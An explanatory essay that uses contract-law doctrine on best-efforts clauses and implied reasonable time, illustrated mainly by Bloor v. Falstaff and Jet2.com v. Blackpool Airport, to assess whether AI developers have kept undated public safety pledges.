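# Best-efforts clauses and implied reasonable time as tests for undated AI safety pledges

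## How contract law handles promises that set no date and no standard of success

Many public safety promises by artificial intelligence (AI) companies set no date and no measure of success. In July 2023, for example, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, announced voluntary commitments at the White House. They committed to "prioritizing research on the societal risks that AI systems can pose", among other things.

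A pledge like this one, in which an AI developer publicly says it will do something for safety, leaves two gaps. It doesn't specify how much effort the developer owes, including how many researchers, how much computing power, or what has to give way when safety research and a new product compete for the same chips. It also sets no deadline, which makes it an undated pledge. Critics can therefore always say the developer has done too little, and the developer can always reply that it has not finished.

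Contracts can also lack a date or a standard of success. A distributor promises to use "best efforts" to sell a product, or a couple agree to sell a flat and forget to write down when the sale will close. Lawyers call a term that requires someone to try, but not to succeed, an efforts clause. American drafters usually write "best efforts", "reasonable efforts" or "commercially reasonable efforts", and English drafters write "endeavours". Judges have been deciding for more than a century when someone has broken such a promise.

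### Promise, breach and proof

Much of the American vocabulary of contract law comes from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981), a summary of judge-made contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It does not bind courts, but they rely on it heavily. It defines a promise as a show of intention to do or not to do some particular thing, which gives the person receiving the promise (the promisee) good reason for "understanding that a commitment has been made" (quoted in Verkerke, *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*). A contract is a promise that the law will enforce, and in most cases the law enforces only a promise made in exchange for money, work or another promise.

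Breach is the failure to do what a binding promise requires. Nonperformance is a broader term, which UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental body in Rome that drafts model rules of private law, defines to include defective and late performance as well as complete failure to perform. The term suits pledges because one can judge whether a company did what it promised before deciding whether the promise was legally binding.

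An implied term is one that a court reads into a contract although the parties never wrote it. No contract can cover everything that might happen. CALI's *Which Promises are Enforced?*, a chapter of an open law textbook, compares the terms that courts supply to a word processor's default font and margins, which apply until the user changes them.

The party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden is normally on the person suing, who must prove both the breach and the loss. Burnham, in *Certainty*, adds that the loss must be proved "to a reasonable certainty". In some disputes over efforts clauses, judges shift part of the burden to the party who made the promise, who must then show that it could not reasonably have done more.

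Most AI pledges are probably not contracts, since the public gives the company nothing in exchange for them, and *Musk v. Altman* shows how hard it is to determine who could sue over one. The contract tests are still useful because they provide a public method for judging whether a party tried, and courts have applied them to real disputes with money at stake.

### Promising a result and promising to try

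Lawyers in the civil-law tradition, which covers most of continental Europe and Latin America, distinguish an obligation of result, which is breached if the result is not achieved, from an obligation of means, which is breached only if the party does not try hard enough. The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a set of model rules that parties can choose to govern their contracts, adopt this distinction in article 5.1.4. That article requires a party with a duty of best efforts to make the efforts that "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would make.

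UNIDROIT's commentary compares two distributors. The first promises to sell 15,000 items in a year and sells 13,000. It has failed to perform, however hard it worked, unless an event beyond its control excuses it. The second promises its best efforts to expand sales and names no figure. A court has to judge it against what a reasonable firm of similar size and experience, with a similar product and similar competitors, would have done about advertising, customer visits and service. A highly specialised firm chosen for its expertise owes more than a less sophisticated one. On that reasoning, a leading AI laboratory would be held to a stricter standard than a start-up that had used the same words.

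Article 5.1.5 lists four factors for deciding which kind of duty a promise creates: the wording, the price and other terms, the risk normally involved in reaching the result, and the other party's influence over the performance. A builder who undertakes that work "will be completed before 31 December" owes the result, while one who undertakes "to try to complete" it by then owes the effort. Where the wording is unclear, the level of risk often determines the duty. A space agency whose past launches failed 22% of the time cannot sensibly have guaranteed that a satellite would reach orbit, so it owes only the diligence that such launches call for in the present state of technology. A merchant who promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June runs no special risk and owes the steel. Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of international commercial law, likewise associates best-efforts terms with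 uncertainty about success when the parties sign.

AI pledges fall on both sides of this line. Publishing a report or setting aside a stated share of computing power resembles the delivery of steel, because the company controls nearly everything the task needs. Making a system safe when nobody yet knows how resembles the launch. One pledge can contain both kinds of duty, much as a firm that repairs a machine may owe best efforts on the repair as a whole and a definite result on the replacement of particular parts. For example, a company that promised to fund research into an unsolved problem has not failed merely because the problem is still unsolved, but the problem's difficulty does not excuse withholding the funds.

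Comparing a firm with a reasonable firm of the same kind is a weak test when the whole industry does little. UNIDROIT addressed a similar problem in article 5.1.6, on the quality of goods and services. Where a contract fixes no quality, performance must be reasonable and "not less than average". The word "reasonable" was added to stop a party from justifying poor performance by pointing to a poor average. In UNIDROIT's example, a company in a country with mediocre cooking orders its anniversary banquet from a renowned restaurant in Paris, and the restaurant cannot serve a meal that merely matches the standards of the company's country. Article 5.1.6 does not govern effort, but the same reasoning suggests that what rival laboratories spend on safety is evidence of what is reasonable, though not necessarily conclusive.

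### The gap in effort

American courts trace the implied duty to make reasonable efforts to *Wood v. Duff-Gordon* (Cardozo, 1917). Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, a fashion designer whose approval helped to sell clothes, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right for at least a year to place her endorsements and market her designs, in return for half the profits. She then endorsed fabrics, dresses and millinery without telling Wood, and kept the money. When Wood sued, she argued that there was no contract because he had never promised to do anything. Cardozo agreed that the document contained no express promise but held that it implied one. Duff-Gordon's only pay was half of whatever Wood's work brought in, so that "[u]nless he gave his efforts, she could never get anything". The exclusive right left her dependent on him, and the document stated that he had a business organisation suited to the job. Cardozo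 therefore concluded that Wood had promised "to use reasonable efforts to bring profits and revenues into existence". New York's highest court decided the case by four votes to three.

The rule later went into the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose article on the sale of goods nearly every American state has enacted in large part. Under section 2-306(2), when a buyer and a seller agree to deal exclusively, the seller must use best efforts to supply the goods and the buyer must use best efforts to promote their sale, unless they agree otherwise. The official comment, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Output, requirements and exclusive dealings*, describes this duty as "reasonable effort and due diligence". The drafters evidently saw little difference between "best" and "reasonable". Severance (2013), in *The Unsettled Law of Best Efforts in California*, also treats the various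 wordings as one standard unless the contract shows otherwise, although courts elsewhere have disagreed.

Severance draws three factors from *Wood*: an exclusive right, no other income for the person who granted it, and no guaranteed payment. A pledge to the public has none of these, so a court that followed *Wood* closely would have little reason to add a duty of effort to a company's announcement that did not already contain one. Cardozo's way of reading is easier to apply to such pledges. He asked what the arrangement would amount to if one side were free to do nothing, and took the answer as evidence of what both sides had meant. A promise to prioritise safety research would amount to nothing if it left every budget and schedule unchanged, so a fair reader has to take it as a promise of some change.

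Later courts have disagreed about whether a party that already has its own reason to try also needs a legal duty to do so. In *Permanence v. Kennametal* (1990), a company had paid $150,000, plus a $100,000 advance on royalties, for an exclusive patent licence. A federal appeals court refused to imply a duty of best efforts, partly because a licensee that has paid so much already wants to make the licence profitable. Schwartz and Lattimore, in *So, You Received A Big Check*, reply that this argument leaves out opportunity cost, the value of what else the licensee could do with the same staff and money. A licensee that wants its money back may still earn more by neglecting the licence and using those resources elsewhere.

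In *Marsu v. Disney* (1999), Disney had paid $500,000 up front and guaranteed $2 million a year for the rights to the cartoon character Marsupilami, and had expressly promised its best efforts to promote it. But Disney's own films, including *Aladdin* and *The Little Mermaid*, took up the staff and time that the promotion needed. Disney conceded in an internal memo to its chief executive in October 1992 that abroad "we have neither the time nor the resources to do Marsu right". The trial court found a breach and awarded more than $8 million in lost profits, and the appeals court upheld the award. AI developers often point out that safety is in their own commercial interest. That may well be true, but they may also have larger competing interests, just as Disney had an interest in Marsupilami but a larger one in its own films.

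### The gap in time

When a contract sets no time for an action, the time "shall be a reasonable time" under section 2-309(1) of the Uniform Commercial Code (New York State Senate, *Absence of Specific Time Provisions; Notice of Termination*, 2014). What is reasonable depends on the "nature, purpose, and circumstances of the action" (Public.Law, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 1-205*, 2014). Judges have worked out which circumstances count in cases that the Code does not govern, such as *Hick v. Raymond*, *Astea v. Time* and *Haines v. New York*. UNIDROIT's article 6.1.1 has the same rule and measures the time from when the contract is made. For a pledge, the nearest equivalent is the day it is announced.

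The Code's article on sales covers only goods, which excludes research and most of what AI developers promise. California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, has a rule for all contracts. Section 1657 of its Civil Code allows a reasonable time when the contract specifies none. If an act can be done instantly, such as paying money, the section requires it immediately once it is clear exactly what must be done. By that logic, a company that has promised to publish a safety report and already has the finished report has much less time than one that must first do the research.

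In *Patel v. Liebermensch* (2008), the Supreme Court of California enforced a contract that gave no closing date. A couple had rented their San Diego flat to Sunil Patel with an option to buy, which he exercised at $298,700. The sellers wanted 90 days to close and the right to 30 more, while Patel wanted to close sooner. A lower court decided that there was no enforceable contract without an agreed time. The Supreme Court reversed because the law supplied a reasonable time. The trial judge had set 60 days, and nobody had argued that this was unreasonable. The sellers could not rely on tax plans they had never mentioned to Patel, because a contract means what its words and circumstances convey to the other side. A developer is in much the same position if it announces a pledge in plain terms and explains years later that it had a slower timetable in mind.

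California has a second rule that helps the party who promised. McComb wrote in *Leonard v. Rose* (1967) that where a contract sets no time, a person who is able to perform does not break the promise until someone demands performance and is refused. The exception is when delay has made performance worthless to the promisee and the person who promised knew that it would. In *Leonard*, a woman's guardian had agreed in December 1950 to have a lawsuit dismissed in exchange for monthly payments. Nobody filed the dismissal until June 1963, but the court found no default because the other side had first asked for it only the day before.

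Both parts of that rule matter for safety pledges. A promise to the public has no single promisee who can make the demand, so a developer could claim for years that nobody entitled to make it had done so. The exception may matter more, because research meant to make a particular generation of AI systems safe loses much of its value once the developer has released those systems. The developer also knows its own release schedule better than anyone.

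### When a gap is too wide to fill

Courts will not fill every gap in a contract. Under section 33 of the Restatement, as quoted in an NYU Law course outline, terms are certain enough if they "provide a basis for determining the existence of a breach" and for choosing a remedy. Section 204 lets a court supply a missing essential term if the parties meant to make a contract and the term is reasonable in the circumstances. *Murr v. Midland National Life Ins. Co* (2014), summarised on Justia, concerned an annuity contract that did not state the interest rate that would apply after the insurer stopped selling new annuities of that type. The customer argued that the missing rate was zero, but the courts used section 204 to supply a reasonable one.

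Section 204 was new in the second Restatement. Speidel (1982), in *Restatement Second*, describes it as part of a long shift in American law from fixed rules to standards such as reasonableness. Samuel Williston, who led the drafting of the first Restatement, thought a court could not attach any obligation to a deal if the parties had left the price to be agreed later. Arthur Corbin, who advised on both Restatements, thought a court should first ask whether the parties meant to be bound and, if they did, should try hard to fill the gap using market customs and prices.

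A New York court took the older, stricter view in *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), which CALI reprints. An architect had promised a draftsman $5 more a week and, at the new year, "a fair share of my profits". The majority held that the profit promise was too vague to enforce, since a fair share might be anything from a token sum to a large part of the total. In 1933 a Maine court enforced a company's promise of "reasonable recognition" for an employee's inventions, reading it as reasonable pay. That phrase is about as vague as "a fair share", but the Maine judges were satisfied that both sides had intended a fair price, and a court can work out the fair value of an invention from evidence.

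Cardozo also sat in *Varney*, and disagreed with the majority's reasoning on this point. He wrote that a promise of a fair share is not always too vague, because custom in some trades might supply the percentage. In his view, the draftsman lost the claim to profits because he had offered no evidence of such a custom. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to "prioritizing" safety research faces the same difficulty. The word has a usable meaning if one can compare the company's spending on that research with its spending on other projects, or with what similar companies spend, but the company itself holds most of those figures.

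## Bloor v. Falstaff: best efforts to keep a beer brand selling

*Bloor v. Falstaff*, a dispute over a declining brand of beer, shows how a court can judge a company's effort when the company holds most of the evidence. *An Effort To Untangle Efforts Standards Under Delaware Law* (Salem, 2018) ranks it among the leading American cases on efforts clauses. Brieant (1978) tried the case in New York without a jury and found in *Bloor v Falstaff Brewing Corporation* that the brewer had broken its best-efforts promise. Friendly (1979) upheld that decision for a federal appeals court in *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation*, but read the promise less strictly and added a rule about who has to prove what.

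### The sale of the brand

P. Ballantine & Sons of Newark, New Jersey, brewed low-priced beer for the north-eastern states. Its sales had been falling since 1961, and it had lost money every year since 1965. In 1969 a property conglomerate with no brewing experience bought nearly all its stock for about $16.3 million. One of the conglomerate's executives testified to having advised the chairman to sell the business the next day. Heavier advertising raised sales, but the brewery lost $15.5 million in 33 months, none of them profitable.

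In March 1972 the Falstaff Brewing Corporation, then the fifth-largest brewer in the United States, bought the Ballantine brand names, distribution system and other assets, but not the brewery. It paid $4 million upfront, plus a royalty of 50 cents on every barrel of the Ballantine brands sold over the next six years. The seller's royalties depended on how much Ballantine beer Falstaff chose to sell, so two clauses protected the seller. Falstaff promised to "use its best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". It also agreed that if it "substantially discontinue[d]" distribution of Ballantine beer, it would pay liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance, of $1.1 million for each year left in the royalty period.

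For three years Falstaff sold Ballantine much as the previous owner had. It spent more than $1 million a year on advertising, discounted heavily, and used its own trucks to supply small shops and bars. It claimed to have lost $22 million on the Ballantine brands in that time. By March 1975 it could not meet its payroll. Paul Kalmanovitz, a businessman with 40 years in brewing, then put in $3 million and later another $10 million, and took control of the board.

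Kalmanovitz cut Ballantine's advertising to about $115,000 a year, closed depots and ended the discounts. He described Falstaff's new sales policy as "We sell beer, F.O.B. the brewery. You come and get it." F.O.B. means that the buyer collects the beer and pays to transport it. Falstaff recovered quickly, earning $8.7 million in 1976 and increasing its working capital from $8.6 million to $20.2 million that year.

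James Bloor, the bankruptcy trustee of the company that had sold the brands, sued Falstaff in July 1976. After the trial, he dropped every complaint about best efforts before May 1975, when Kalmanovitz took over operations. Kalmanovitz had played no part in the 1972 promise, but neither judge treated the change of control as reducing what Falstaff owed. Similarly, a change of leadership would not excuse an AI developer for dropping an earlier pledge.

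### Ballantine's sales and those of similar brewers

Ballantine's falling sales proved little by themselves, because nearly all small American brewers were losing business. Total beer consumption was growing by about 4% a year, while the five big national brewers were growing by 12%, mostly at the expense of smaller firms. About 866 brewers operated after Prohibition, and only 40 remained by 1978. Brieant therefore compared Ballantine with Rheingold and Schaefer, two other cheap beers sold mainly in the north-east. The table shows each beer's sales as a share of its 1974 sales. That was the last full year before Kalmanovitz took control, and Ballantine sold about 1.4 million barrels that year.

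| Year | Ballantine sales (barrels) | Ballantine as % of 1974 | Rheingold and Schaefer combined as % of 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 974,774 | 69.3 | 98.9 |
| 1976 | 582,964 | 41.4 | 86.7 |
| 1977 | 518,899 | 36.9 | 70.4 |

Ballantine also did worse in other comparisons. Friendly reports that sales by all brewers outside the top 15 rose 2.24% in 1975 and fell 13.08% in 1976, while Ballantine's fell 29.72% and 45.81%. His Ballantine figures do not match the barrel counts, which give falls of about 31% and 59% from 1974, but Ballantine did much worse than those brewers on either set of figures. Under the same management, Falstaff's own label sold 52% of its 1972 volume in 1977, while Ballantine sold 33% of its 1972 volume.

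### What Falstaff did and failed to do

The two sides disagreed about how to measure effort. Falstaff stressed that it had promised "its" best efforts, and argued that a company short of cash owed only what it could afford. Bloor's lawyers proposed comparing Falstaff's efforts with what the "average, prudent comparable" brewer would have done, using a phrase from an earlier case.

Brieant took something from both arguments. Falstaff had not promised to sell Ballantine the way a giant such as Anheuser-Busch might have sold it, so its own abilities and opportunities counted. But those abilities included more than money. They included the marketing skill and experience that an ordinary brewer of its kind would have, and Falstaff owed a good-faith effort to the extent of its "total capabilities". Brieant found that it had fallen short from September 1975 onwards, mainly in these ways:

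- It closed four of its six retail depots, including the one at North Bergen, New Jersey, which supplied small shops and bars around New York. That depot was losing about $2.2 million a year, but nobody studied what closing it would do to Ballantine. Falstaff's president testified that the company was prepared to lose the whole New York and New Jersey area.
- It gave New York City to Thomas Fatato, a distributor who owned a competing brand. Fatato served at most 2,000 of the 15,000 or more accounts that the depot had supplied, and draught sales of Ballantine in the city fell by more than 90%.
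- It turned away Guinness-Harp, an importer and distributor that offered in autumn 1975 to carry Ballantine to about 13,000 of the city's 15,000 licensed retailers. Falstaff replied that it wanted to give Fatato a chance and did not want to "invite competition".
- It closed its advertising department, cut its sales staff and left promotion to its distributors, paying half the cost when they asked.
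- It stopped setting sales goals for the salesmen it still had.

Falstaff also had a motive to neglect the brand. It put the same beer in Ballantine and Falstaff cans but earned about $4.20 a barrel more on its own label, even before subtracting the royalty it owed on Ballantine.

Brieant accepted that a shortage of cash might have justified some cuts in late 1975. But that shortage could not explain why Falstaff had refused the Guinness-Harp offer or stopped setting sales goals, because accepting the offer and setting goals would have cost nothing. The same test is useful for safety pledges. A developer can always say it could not afford a larger research budget, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise. It will have much more trouble explaining why it never set an internal target for the pledged work or why it turned down free outside help.

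Falstaff's excuse for refusing Guinness-Harp was its belief that a union contract barred it from appointing an official distributor in the area. Brieant answered that the contract did not prevent Guinness-Harp from collecting the beer in Rhode Island, as Fatato did. The contract would also have expired in May 1976 if Falstaff had given proper notice, and Ballantine did not have to bear the consequences of Falstaff's negligence. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse nonperformance by pointing to an obstacle its own carelessness had created.

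On appeal, Friendly disagreed with one of Brieant's findings. Falstaff had argued that its cuts affected both labels equally, which judges a company's effort by what it does for its own comparable projects. Brieant rejected this argument partly because Falstaff had advertised its own beer, but not Ballantine, extensively in Texas and Missouri, and had sold its own beer there for less than Ballantine. Friendly accepted these facts but did not consider the treatment unfair. Texas was Falstaff's home territory, distributors there shared the cost of advertising, and the low price was part of a promotion for a special can marking the American bicentennial.

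Falstaff still lost despite the mistake, because equal treatment was only the minimum. The clause required it to treat Ballantine as well as its own brands, but Friendly added that "it does not follow that it required no more". Falstaff could let sales of its own label fall if that made money, since it had promised nobody to keep them high. A developer that cuts safety research and product research by the same percentage could make Falstaff's argument, but the argument would fail if the developer had pledged to prioritise safety.

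### How much money a promise to try can cost

On appeal, Falstaff relied on *Feld v. Levy*, which New York's highest court decided in 1975. Levy, a wholesale bakery, turned stale and misshapen loaves into breadcrumbs. It had agreed to sell its entire output of crumbs to the Crushed Toast Company at six cents a pound, and either side could cancel on six months' notice. Levy found the work uneconomical and asked for seven cents, but the buyer refused. Levy then dismantled its toasting oven without giving notice and sold the old bread to makers of animal food, and the buyer sued.

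The contract had no efforts clause, so the court asked what good faith required of a seller who had promised its whole output. It held that Levy could stop making crumbs before the notice period ended only if continuing would endanger its entire business or cause losses that were "more than trivial". Making less profit than expected, or even none, was not enough. The court sent the case to trial because nobody had shown how large the losses were.

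Falstaff argued that it therefore had no duty to do anything for Ballantine that would cause more than trivial losses, and that Brieant had ignored this limit. Brieant had written in a footnote that financial hardship, even insolvency, does not excuse a party from performing a contract. He cited a 1968 New York case about a hotel that had closed while it still had a contract with a parking garage. Friendly pointed out that the court in that case had decided only that a trial was needed, and he doubted that Brieant had applied so harsh a rule. In Friendly's view, Brieant had not required Falstaff to bankrupt itself, or even to sell Ballantine at a substantial loss.

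### Indifference and the burden of proof

Friendly accepted that Falstaff did not have to "spend itself into bankruptcy" for Ballantine, and that an emergency could justify deep cuts. But he held that once Falstaff was safe from insolvency, the steep fall in Ballantine's sales compared with other brewers' obliged it "at least to explore" whether it could slow the decline without substantial losses. Falstaff had not done so. Kalmanovitz had expressed contempt at trial for "studies" and "projections", and had not even consulted the regional manager before closing the North Bergen depot.

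The royalty was an essential part of the price, so even without an efforts clause Falstaff would have owed some good-faith effort to sell Ballantine, on the principle of *Wood v. Duff-Gordon*. The clause went further and required best efforts towards a high volume of sales, and Friendly italicised "high". Falstaff could still consider its own profits, but it could not pursue them "without fair consideration of the effect on Ballantine volume".

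Both judges drew on *Van Valkenburgh v. Hayden* (1972) to decide when a company has favoured its own interests too far. A publisher that had fallen out with an author hired someone else to write a very similar book, then promoted it to the people who had been buying the first one. New York's highest court accepted that a publisher may act in its own interest even if an author's royalties suffer somewhat, but not when its conduct is "so manifestly harmful to the author" that the publisher must have seen the harm. The publisher in that case had acted in clear bad faith. Falstaff had no grudge against Ballantine, so *Bloor* extends the idea to companies that neglect a product without any hostility.

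Friendly held that Bloor had to show only that Falstaff "simply didn't care about Ballantine's volume" and was content to let it plummet as long as that suited its overall profits. The trial judge had been entitled to draw that conclusion from the evidence. Bloor did not have to show which steps Falstaff should have taken to keep sales up. The burden then shifted to Falstaff to prove that there was "nothing significant it could have done" to promote Ballantine without financial disaster, which it could not do.

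This burden shift suits promises whose performance outsiders cannot see. A critic of an AI developer rarely knows which experiments its safety team could have run with more computing power, and under Friendly's rule would not need to know. The critic would need evidence beyond a poor result that the developer did not care whether it kept the pledge. In *Bloor*, that evidence was a large unexplained gap between Ballantine and similar brands, the absence of any study or search for alternatives, and the executives' own words.

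However, those words came from sworn testimony, and Bloor also had Falstaff's letters and internal records. Without a lawsuit, members of the public cannot force a company to produce such evidence. Outside a courtroom, the burden shift can only be a standard of fair argument. Once others have shown good reason to think a developer indifferent, the developer ought to explain itself, but nobody can make it do so.

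The rule has two other weaknesses. Friendly cited no earlier case for the shift, and he did not say exactly how much money the promise could oblige a company to lose. At one point he describes a duty to explore steps "not involving substantial losses", but at another he excuses inaction only when the company faces the prospect of financial disaster. *Feld* would excuse a seller facing any losses that were more than trivial. A company might have to run a moderately expensive advertising campaign under one of these three standards but not under another. Friendly did not have to choose between them, because Falstaff had also refused to take steps that were free.

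Friendly called New York law on the subject "far from clear" and regretted that a federal court had to apply it. Federal judges heard the case only because the parties came from different states, and their reading of New York law does not bind New York's own courts. Later judges have not settled the matter. Salem quotes a 1999 decision that called the standard for best efforts "murky", and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Commercial Division Update Enforcement of Best Efforts Clauses* reports continuing disagreement in New York over whether such clauses need objective criteria to be enforceable.

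### Why a 63% fall was not a discontinuance

Bloor also claimed the liquidated damages. If Falstaff had substantially discontinued distribution in September 1975, it would have owed about $2.8 million for the 31 months that remained. Ballantine's sales fell by 63.12% between 1974 and 1977. Bloor argued that allowing such a fall amounted to substantially discontinuing distribution, but both courts disagreed.

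Brieant began with the rule that a court should prefer a reading that gives every part of a contract some effect. If a steep decline counted as discontinuance, the best-efforts clause would have no effect. The size of the payment also supported a narrower reading of discontinuance. At 50 cents a barrel, $1.1 million is the royalty on 2.2 million barrels a year, far more than Falstaff ever sold under the Ballantine brands, so the parties had evidently meant that sum for something close to a complete halt. Falstaff had never stopped selling Ballantine to anyone who would pay more than it cost to make, and had raised the number of distributors carrying the brand from 106 to 644.

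General market conditions can also account for a little under half of Ballantine's decline. In Brieant's comparison, Rheingold and Schaefer lost about 30% of their volume over the same three years. Friendly added that 518,899 barrels were "not a negligible amount of beer".

Bloor also argued that closing the North Bergen depot was itself a discontinuance of "distribution". Friendly replied that brewers normally distribute through independent wholesalers. On Bloor's theory, Falstaff would have owed the money even if its new methods had stopped the decline. Falstaff's fault was failing to make sure the wholesalers distributed the beer as well as its own trucks had.

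The two clauses therefore covered different failures. A company can break a promise to use its best efforts while still doing much of the promised work. A developer accused of neglecting a safety pledge will often answer, truthfully, that it still employs safety researchers and publishes their papers. That is a good defence against a charge of abandoning the work, but Falstaff could likewise point to its 644 distributors, and it still lost on the best-efforts clause.

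### Working out what was lost

Damages for breach are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. Nobody could know how much Ballantine beer Falstaff would have sold if it had been diligent, so Brieant estimated the amount from similar firms. Bloor's expert had compared Ballantine with six groups of beers, starting from 1972. Brieant started from 1974 instead, because Bloor had dropped all complaints about the period before Kalmanovitz. He also replaced the six groups with Rheingold and Schaefer, which experts for both sides had accepted as comparable with Ballantine.

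The method assumes that, with best efforts, Ballantine would have declined only as fast as the other two beers combined. In 1976, for example, those two sold 86.74% of their 1974 volume. The same share of Ballantine's 1974 volume is 1,220,431 barrels, or 637,511 more than Falstaff sold, and the seller lost 50 cents on each missing barrel. For the first three months of 1978, which came after the trial, Brieant projected the trends and assumed sales at 50% of the 1974 rate with best efforts and 30% without.

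| Period | Estimated sales with best efforts (barrels) | Actual or projected sales (barrels) | Lost royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 1975 | 463,834 | 324,970 | $69,431.60 |
| 1976 | 1,220,431 | 582,920 | $318,755.00 |
| 1977 | 991,090 | 518,901 | $236,094.50 |
| January to March 1978 | 175,875 | 105,525 | $35,175.00 |

These losses come to $659,456.10, from which Brieant made two deductions. He took off $29,193.50 for sales lost because Kalmanovitz had in 1976 banned practices such as buying rounds of drinks in bars to win custom and giving large restaurant chains secret rebates. Best efforts did not require Falstaff to break the law, and Brieant based the amount on an internal study that had predicted a drop of 5% to 5.5%. He took off another $1,734.50 because German brewers had forced Falstaff to stop using the name "Munich" on one of the beers. That left $628,528.10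 for the broken promise. Royalties that Falstaff had underpaid or withheld on beer it did sell brought the total to $1,302,310.60, plus interest.

Friendly upheld the calculation but admitted that it might be too generous. Rheingold had halted production for part of 1974, which made its later sales look better by comparison. Schaefer had apparently kept its sales up only by running large losses, though Falstaff had not pressed that objection clearly enough for the court to consider it. Falstaff had no duty to copy everything the two rivals did. But because the seller had already proved that the breach caused it some loss, it needed only a "stable foundation for a reasonable estimate" of the amount, and the party that broke the contract bore the risk of error.

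The $628,528 award for two and a half years of insufficient effort was still less than the nearly $900,000 a year that Falstaff saved by cutting Ballantine's advertising alone. Safety pledges don't usually involve royalties, so the damages for failing to keep one can't be calculated in a similar way. Comparing a company with similar firms can still help separate the part of a shortfall that the whole industry shares from the part that the company has to explain.

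### Goldberg's criticism

Victor Goldberg, a contracts scholar at Columbia Law School, has repeatedly criticized this line of cases. Goldberg (2000), in *In Search of Best Efforts*, proposes a reinterpretation of *Bloor*. Goldberg (2007), in *Desperately Seeking Consideration*, attacks the broader idea that courts should enforce loose standards such as good faith and best efforts, and treats *Feld* and *Bloor* as examples of the same fault. He argues that New York courts require a party to continue activities that lose money, "just not too much money", but never say how much is too much.

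Goldberg mainly criticizes *Feld*, and thinks the court already had the figures it claimed to need. Levy had offered to continue at seven cents a pound and shut down at six, so six cents evidently did not cover the cost of running the oven, and the dispute was over a penny a pound. Old bread was a waste product, and if Levy had been paying someone to haul it away, nobody would have thought Levy had a duty to keep producing it for the haulier. The buyer also had other suppliers and could store crumbs for a long time, so it needed little protection.

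A firm that depends on another firm's decisions can protect itself with a minimum quantity, a fee for standing by, or liquidated damages. Each puts a price on the other firm's freedom and lets that firm decide whether to pay. Goldberg believes the parties set such prices better than a judge who applies a vague standard years later. If they had wanted a vague standard, "they could have written it in".

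Falstaff's lawyers agreed to the words "best efforts" in the *Bloor* contract, so the complaint that courts impose duties nobody accepted does not apply to this case, whatever its force against *Feld*. The complaint about forced losses is only partly right. Brieant found that Falstaff had refused opportunities that would have cost it nothing, and those refusals would have been hard to defend under any reading of the clause. The criticism is stronger against the damages, which were based on the sales of a rival that had apparently kept its volume by losing a great deal of money. Falstaff may therefore have paid damages for not taking heavy losses that the clause never required it to take.

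The negotiations give Goldberg some support. Ballantine's side had asked for a guaranteed minimum royalty, the kind of protection Goldberg recommends, but dropped the demand when Falstaff agreed to buy a doubtful debt of about $830,000 from it. The court arguably gave back some of the protection against low sales that the seller had given up. But a minimum royalty would have obliged Falstaff to pay even if it tried hard and failed. The seller had kept the best-efforts clause, which protected it only if Falstaff did not try.

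The same negotiations cast doubt on the idea that businesses fine-tune their contracts. The two sides settled the deal in a single session of 33 or 34 hours, without a break for meals, and Brieant found at least two serious errors in the resulting wording. Gergen, Goldberg and colleagues (2007), in *Transactional Economics*, debated the wider programme at a conference of contracts scholars. Mark Gergen of the University of Texas expected that Goldberg would "vitiate the duties of good faith and best efforts", and doubted that judges would cooperate. He argued that judges who meet the parties find it hard to suppress an instinct for fairness, so they might respond to strict rules by bending them.

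Goldberg's argument assumes two parties who can each bargain for protection. But a developer writes its safety pledge alone, and the public cannot ask for a minimum budget or a payment if the work stops. If the developer chooses a vague standard when it could have named a figure, it has little ground to complain that others have to judge its effort by that standard.

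## Jet2.com v. Blackpool Airport: when an efforts promise is too vague to enforce

Falstaff had promised to try for a high volume of beer sales, which a court can count. Many promises to try have vaguer aims, and some are so vague that no judge could tell whether anyone had pursued them. In *Jet2.com v. Blackpool Airport* (2012), the English Court of Appeal split two to one over whether an airport's promise to promote an airline was too vague to enforce.

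### The letter and the opening hours

Jet2.com, a low-cost airline, and Blackpool Airport, a small airport in north-west England, made a 15-year agreement in September 2005. The agreement was a short letter on the airline's notepaper, prepared with little help from lawyers. Mackie (2011), who tried the case in *Jet2.Com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd*, quotes the two promises in the letter's first clause. Both sides would "use their best endeavours to promote Jet2.com's low cost services", and the airport would use "all reasonable endeavours" to offer a "cost base" that helped Jet2.com keep its fares low. Later clauses fixed the charge per passenger and the airport's £750,000 contribution to marketing. The letter did not deal with opening hours.

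The airport's published hours were 7 am to 9 pm, but for more than four years it also handled Jet2 flights outside them. In summer 2007 the first departure left at 6 am and the last arrival landed at 12.15 am. Opening outside those hours for a single flight cost far more than the flight brought in, and the airport was already losing money. A subsidiary of the construction group Balfour Beatty bought control in 2008. Ryanair, the airport's biggest customer, left the next year, and annual passenger numbers fell from 439,000 to 277,000. The new owners pressed Jet2 to base a third aircraft at Blackpool, but Jet2 declined.

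On 22 October 2010 the airport gave a week's notice that it would refuse flights scheduled outside its published hours. Jet2 had to divert two flights to Manchester. It obtained an injunction and sued, relying partly on an email from that July in which the airport's company secretary wrote that "we could make it really difficult for them to operate". The airport denied any plan to drive Jet2 out. The main issue at trial, however, was what the letter meant.

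The airport argued that "promote" meant advertise, but Mackie read it as "advance" because a separate clause already covered marketing. Both sides knew in 2005 that a low-cost airline needs its aircraft to make two or three return trips a day in summer, which requires early departures and late arrivals. Ryanair and another airline were already flying from Blackpool outside the published hours. Mackie thought that, if anything, the parties had left out opening hours because the point was too obvious to mention. He found a breach but refused to declare what hours the airport must keep for the next ten years, since the answer would depend on facts that might change.

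### The majority and the dissent

On appeal, the airport compared the first clause to a preamble, which describes the purpose of a deal without binding anyone (Short and Abro, *Have you done your best?*, 2012). It also argued that the clause was too uncertain to enforce. Lord Justice Moore-Bick, with whom Lord Justice Longmore agreed, rejected both points. *Problems of uncertainty endeavours clauses*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, quotes his distinction between clauses too uncertain to create any duty and those that create a duty whose limits are hard to define in advance but which "can nonetheless be given practical content". The promise to promote Jet2's business was of the second kind and required the airport to do what it reasonably could to help that business "succeed and grow".

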